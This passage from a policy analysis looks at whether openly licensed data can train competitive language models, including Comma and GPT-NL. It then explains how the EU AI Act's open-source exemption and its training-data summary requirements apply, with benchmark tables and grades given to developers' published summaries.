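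They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The table compares the second model with others of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. The scores come from the model card for *Comma v0.1-2T*.

| Model | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | Coding (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
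|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Twin | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Open data can therefore support a language model about as good as Llama 2, which Tarkowski had examined in 2023. Comma's lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from coding, where openly licensed material is plentiful. Without the two coding tests, Comma averages 60.6 to Llama 2's 62.1.

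It is much less clear whether open data could support today's largest models. To reach two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to train Comma on some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. The researchers warn against treating this as a fair comparison, but it shows the scale at which developers were already working in 2025.

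Smaller projects have had good results within these limits. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on the Common Pile alone, and it was the strongest open model of its size in the paper's tests. Open data has also worked well for fine-tuning. *Multi-SFT* (2026) assembled about 500,000 instructions and answers in five European languages from permissively licensed data and models. In the four languages other than English, training on this dataset worked better than training on the original English sources, which include output from closed models. It worked about as well in English. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained, so these results don't show whether open data could have produced that model.

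A looser rule would make more text available. The chip company AMD trained *Instella* (2025), a family of 3-billion-parameter models, on data that anyone can obtain, and found it competitive with leading open-weight models of similar size. Data that anyone can obtain may not have an open licence, so Instella is better evidence for Johnston's compromise than for Barker's strict rule.

The shortage is worse in languages other than English. The Common Pile is mainly English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection, which has about 155 billion tokens. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* contributes 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other training collection contained.

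### What GPT-NL shows about asking permission

GPT-NL is a harder case because it is built for a smaller language and under a strict rule about permission. The Dutch research organisation TNO and its public partners use only text that is in the public domain, openly licensed or licensed directly to them. The training data excludes Wikipedia but includes the archives of most major Dutch news publishers, so GPT-NL is not an open data model. According to slides by GPT-NL (2026), it has 26 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

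Keller criticised the project in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026). He compared it with Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers use web pages unless the owners have opted out. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four Dutch tests, which covered factual knowledge, summarising, reading comprehension and grammar. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above chance. Keller concluded that declining to use data the law allows "produces a model that cannot compete".

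That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. Keller acknowledges that Apertus had a larger and different training corpus, and that GPT-NL's scores are provisional because they date from before its instruction tuning, when a model learns to follow requests. Comma is also a counterexample, since its makers refused unlicensed text too and the model still matched Llama 2 in English. GPT-NL had fewer than 55 billion tokens of Dutch, while a single EU-funded web crawl contains over 150 billion. The scarcity of permitted Dutch text, made worse by leaving out Wikipedia, may explain GPT-NL's scores as much as the principle of asking first does.

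The project's research manager, Frank Brinkkemper, is more optimistic. He called early results encouraging, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the first customers are trying out early versions on local infrastructure. For an organisation with highly sensitive files, the control that comes with running the model locally may matter more than slightly higher benchmark scores.

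Keller also criticises the payment terms. The news publishers received nothing up front and will share half of the net licence revenue with the other contributors. That will be very little money if few customers pay for the model. He would instead put a levy on all commercial use of models trained on publicly available information. The proceeds would support libraries and open content platforms as well as rights holders, and the levy would replace the right to opt out of AI training under EU copyright law.

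A levy would provide the reciprocity that the white paper called for, and it would reach companies that would never sign a deal like GPT-NL's. But it would weaken preference signals, because copyright holders could no longer refuse training, only be paid for it. Creators who object to the training itself would lose the protection that Tarkowski had hoped to strengthen.

### Data in Europe's Open Source Strategy

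The European Commission announced an Open Source Strategy on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Tarkowski and Aditya Singh reviewed it two weeks later in Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026). They welcomed its plans to favour open source in public procurement and to pay for the upkeep of essential software. They mainly criticised the Commission for narrowing the strategy's scope to code. An earlier consultation had also covered data, design and content, but the strategy left out resources such as OpenStreetMap, Wikimedia and shared scientific datasets.

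The Commission wants Europe to build open source frontier models. Tarkowski and Singh warned that without attention to data, European models would keep training "on an increasingly impoverished base". They acknowledged that the Commission's separate Data Union Strategy points in the right direction, so the lack of attention to data may partly reflect how the Commission divides its work. Still, the small size of the German and Dutch collections supports their concern.

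They asked the Commission to confirm that existing copyright exceptions allow training on lawfully accessible data, and to build a European data commons managed by public data labs. Confirming the exceptions would give developers more text to train on but not the right to share it, so outsiders who want to inspect a model's data or retrain the model would still depend on the data commons.

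## Deciding whether a model qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act requires less documentation from a company that releases an open-source general-purpose model than from one that sells access to a closed model. The Act has its own test for whether a model is open source, and on training data it is much easier to pass than the OSI's. A developer can qualify without publishing the data or describing it in the detail that the OSI's definition requires.

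The test has four steps:

1. Decide whether the product is a system, which falls under Article 2(12), or a general-purpose model, which falls under Article 53(2).
2. For a model, check that the licence is free and open source and that the developer doesn't charge.
3. Check that the weights are public, along with information on the model's architecture and usage.
4. Check that the model poses no systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

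### Systems and models

A system is a finished application, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the trained component inside it. Article 2(12) exempts open source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, serve a prohibited purpose or fall under Article 50, which sets transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content. An open source chatbot, for example, is not exempt, because Article 50 applies to it. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that the exemption covers only minimal-risk systems, which have no duties under the Act anyway.

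The exemption for models is worth more. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains how it interprets the exemption's conditions and says that a company that builds its own model into an application must follow the rules for both the model and the application. The guidelines aren't binding, but developers have good reason to follow them because the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

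### The licence, and what counts as charging

To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission does not accept a licence as open source if, for example, it limits use to research, bans redistribution, or requires services above a certain number of users to get an extra licence, as Llama 2's does.

The guidelines are less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond crediting the developer and sharing under the same terms. A later one accepts restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular users. BLOOM's licence, which forbids a list of harmful uses, might pass under the later paragraph, though the OSI's reviewers had said BLOOM needed a different licence.

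To qualify, developers may not charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. Charging includes offering the model free for academic use but not for commercial use, and hosting it only on a website that shows paid advertisements. It also includes requiring personal data before download, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. Developers may still sell optional support and premium versions, as long as the model itself stays free.

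The third, simpler step is to check that the developer has published the weights and described the architecture in enough detail for others to use and modify the model. The developer must also publish usage information that covers at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what people need to build it into a system. This step doesn't require the developer to publish the training code or data.

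### Which duties fall away

Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that an open model that poses no systemic risk is exempt from three duties. The table also lists the extra duties that Article 55 imposes on models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request (Article 53(1)(a)) | No | Yes |
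| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Article 53(1)(b)) | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere (Article 54) | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | Yes |

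The copyright policy must cover opt-outs. If a newspaper has validly reserved its rights against text and data mining, the developer must detect and respect the reservation, however open the model is. Publishing the training data summary is also a duty rather than a condition of the exemption, so a developer who fails to publish one breaks the Act but keeps the exemption.

### What changed in 2026

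The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but the test for models stayed the same. The European Commission's official online version of *Article 53* marks every amendment and shows none.

The amendment matters more for systems than for models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and added new prohibited categories. The prohibitions also apply to open source systems, so the exemption in Article 2(12) is now slightly narrower.

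A developer who wrongly claims the exemption for a model now risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, test models and order their recall. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

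### A model with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a company releases a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. The licence is open, the download is free, and the company publishes the weights and the information on architecture and usage. It also has a copyright policy and publishes the required summary of its training data, but discloses nothing else about the data.

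For ordinary large language models, the European Commission accepts a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 21 times the 10²³ operations above which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose, and about a fifth of the threshold for systemic risk. The model qualifies even if the estimate is off by 30%, the error the Commission allows in such estimates.

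The company could lose the exemption even if it released its model just as openly. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold, and by 2025 the much smaller Qwen3 8B had been trained on 36 trillion. Computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts towards the threshold if the company keeps that data private. Companies can contest the presumption that a model over the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it as posing such risk.

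Anyone who fine-tunes the model will usually have no duties as a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would be 7 × 10²³ operations, or about 1.7 trillion more tokens. Even then, the modifier's summary and copyright policy would cover only the added data.

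The same model fails the OSI's definition because the company hasn't described all the training data or listed where others can get it, and the official summary isn't detailed enough to provide that information. The model would still fail if the company released all its code.

| | AI Act's exemption | OSI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under an open licence | Required | Required |
| Restrictions on harmful uses | Possibly allowed, if proportionate | Not allowed |
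| Complete training and data-processing code | Not required | Required |
| Information about the data | A public summary, as a separate duty | A full description and two lists of sources |
| The data itself | Not required | Not required |
| Limit on training compute | In effect, through the systemic risk rule | None |

The Open Source AI Definition and the AI Act look similar on whether data must be open, but they differ greatly for someone who wants to study or rebuild a model. The definition is stricter in some ways but not all, since a very large model could meet it in full and still get no exemption under the Act.

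### Open Future's objections to the exemption

Open Future had argued for a different arrangement before the Act was final. In July 2023 it signed EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper also signed by Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION, which publishes open datasets. The paper responded to the European Parliament's draft, which would have required every developer of a large model to run a quality management system and keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had been an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years, and the paper said that such projects lacked the money and staff to comply.

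The signatories proposed baseline duties for all models, open or closed, rather than a general exemption. These duties would cover transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or above some threshold. The signatories regarded good documentation as part of any successful open source project, since new contributors depend on it.

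The negotiators adopted a tiered scheme much like this one in December 2023, then added an exemption for open models. Keller objected within days, in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). He argued that the exemption frees developers from producing documentation that well-run open projects produce anyway. Open models could therefore end up less documented than closed ones, and companies would have a reason to adopt open licences to avoid the paperwork while ignoring the spirit of those licences. He wanted to limit the exemption to systems and regulate models through the tiers.

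Keller was right about the written duties, because the maker of a closed model must be ready to give the AI Office a file on where its data came from and how it was selected and cleaned, while the maker of a comparable open model doesn't have to prepare one. His argument is weaker for volunteers, who may document a project well for its contributors and still struggle to keep a legal file up to date. Excusing developers outside the EU from appointing a representative is easier to defend, because it saves them money without hiding anything about the model.

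Tarkowski's objection in Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards for open source* (March 2024) went further. He noted that the EU was the first legislator to define open source AI, and that other countries might copy its definition. Under Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, open models are considered highly transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. That condition does not include training data. Tarkowski thought the legislators had trusted developers to document their data out of habit, and cited Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral as evidence that no such habit existed.

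According to Recital 104, the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law. The European Commission repeats this reasoning in its guidelines. The Act therefore doesn't take data transparency for granted, although Tarkowski had suggested that it does. But the recital also supports his main point, that a model can count as open source while people learn little about its data. The AI Office can now demand information from any provider, which helps regulators but not the public.

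Jordan Maris also replied, in the forum thread for the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. He says he created the exemption while working for the EU, and he later joined the OSI. He recalled that nobody knew at the time what open source AI meant, and that lawmakers kept raising the legal problems with open data that the OSI also cites. If the law required open data, one copyrighted image in a dataset could make every model trained on it proprietary and impose new legal duties on all their developers.

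This is a good argument against making open data a legal condition. It doesn't explain why the Act requires so little description of the data, since a stray image would not invalidate a description. Maris also defended the OSI's definition. He said that describing data to its standard takes so much work that releasing the data is almost always easier, and that he knew of no compliant system that withheld its dataset. Another participant replied that the definition's requirement for adequate detail was as vague as the Act's requirement for a "sufficiently detailed" summary.

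Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues, much as Keller does about Article 2(12), that without a precise definition the Act encourages "openish" systems. The Commission's guidelines have since made the licence test for models fairly precise. But they could not add a condition about data to Article 53(2), so the gap Tarkowski identified remains.

### From the blueprint to the official template

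The summary is compulsory for both open and closed models, so it matters a lot how detailed it has to be. The Act leaves that to a template from the AI Office. In June 2024, more than a year before the template appeared, Warso, Gahntz and Keller published a blueprint for it, *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024), on behalf of Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation.

The summary began as a concession to copyright holders, who wanted to know whether developers had used their works. Warso and colleagues argued that it should serve more people. Under the Act, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests" exercise their rights under EU law. They took these parties to include people whose personal data is in a training set, researchers looking for bias, and small companies competing with large ones.

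The AI Office published its template on 24 July 2025. Warso reviewed it within a week in Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). She found that the Office adopted the blueprint's broad view of legitimate interests, its categories of data sources, and its coverage of every training stage, but asked for much less detail than the blueprint did.

| | Blueprint | Official template |
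|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | Precise totals and each dataset's share | Broad ranges |
| Scraped websites | The top 5% or 100,000 domains, listed separately for text, images and video | The top 10% of domains, "in a representative manner across all modalities" |
| Licensed data | The source, the licence and whether the deal is exclusive | Minimal disclosure |
| Filtering and labelling | Methods, reasons and cut-off points | General descriptions |

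The rule on websites covers a larger share of domains but may reveal less. Suppose a developer trained a model on a huge amount of text and a small collection of videos. Ranking all the sites by size in a single list could exclude every video site from the top 10%. If the developer measured size in bytes, the list might leave out the text sites instead. The template doesn't say which measure to use. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported the same uncertainty a week later.

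Warso blamed industry lobbying for the missing detail, but the AI Office had some legal basis for leaving it out. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. That makes it hard to insist on disclosure of a filter's cut-off points. It doesn't justify an ambiguous rule on websites, which a copyright holder would look for first.

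### What developers have published

New models have needed a training-data summary since August 2025, but few developers published one for most of the following year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five to review by March 2026. Four passed, including those for the Swiss model Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the companies were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first.

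The start of enforcement brought a surge in new summaries, but most were vague, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August 2026. Many named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions the developer had used, so nobody could work out which pages were in the training data. None listed the specific websites the developer had crawled. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, also struggled to find some of the summaries.

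A later count, in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked one. Both figures had at least doubled since August. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
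| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These grades reflect a strict reading of the law, and Gahntz helped write both the blueprint and the study behind the grading. Still, the results for Pleias, Apertus and SmolLM show that small teams can produce a detailed summary, so the large companies can hardly claim it is impossible.

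The grades also support Tarkowski's objection. The best summaries come from developers committed to openness, but DeepSeek-V4 and Phi-4, which also have downloadable weights, score below the closed models in the table. Phi-4 is old enough that Microsoft has until August 2027 to comply. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, is on the lab's list of models that need a summary and don't appear to have one. Its open licence doesn't excuse OpenAI from publishing a summary.
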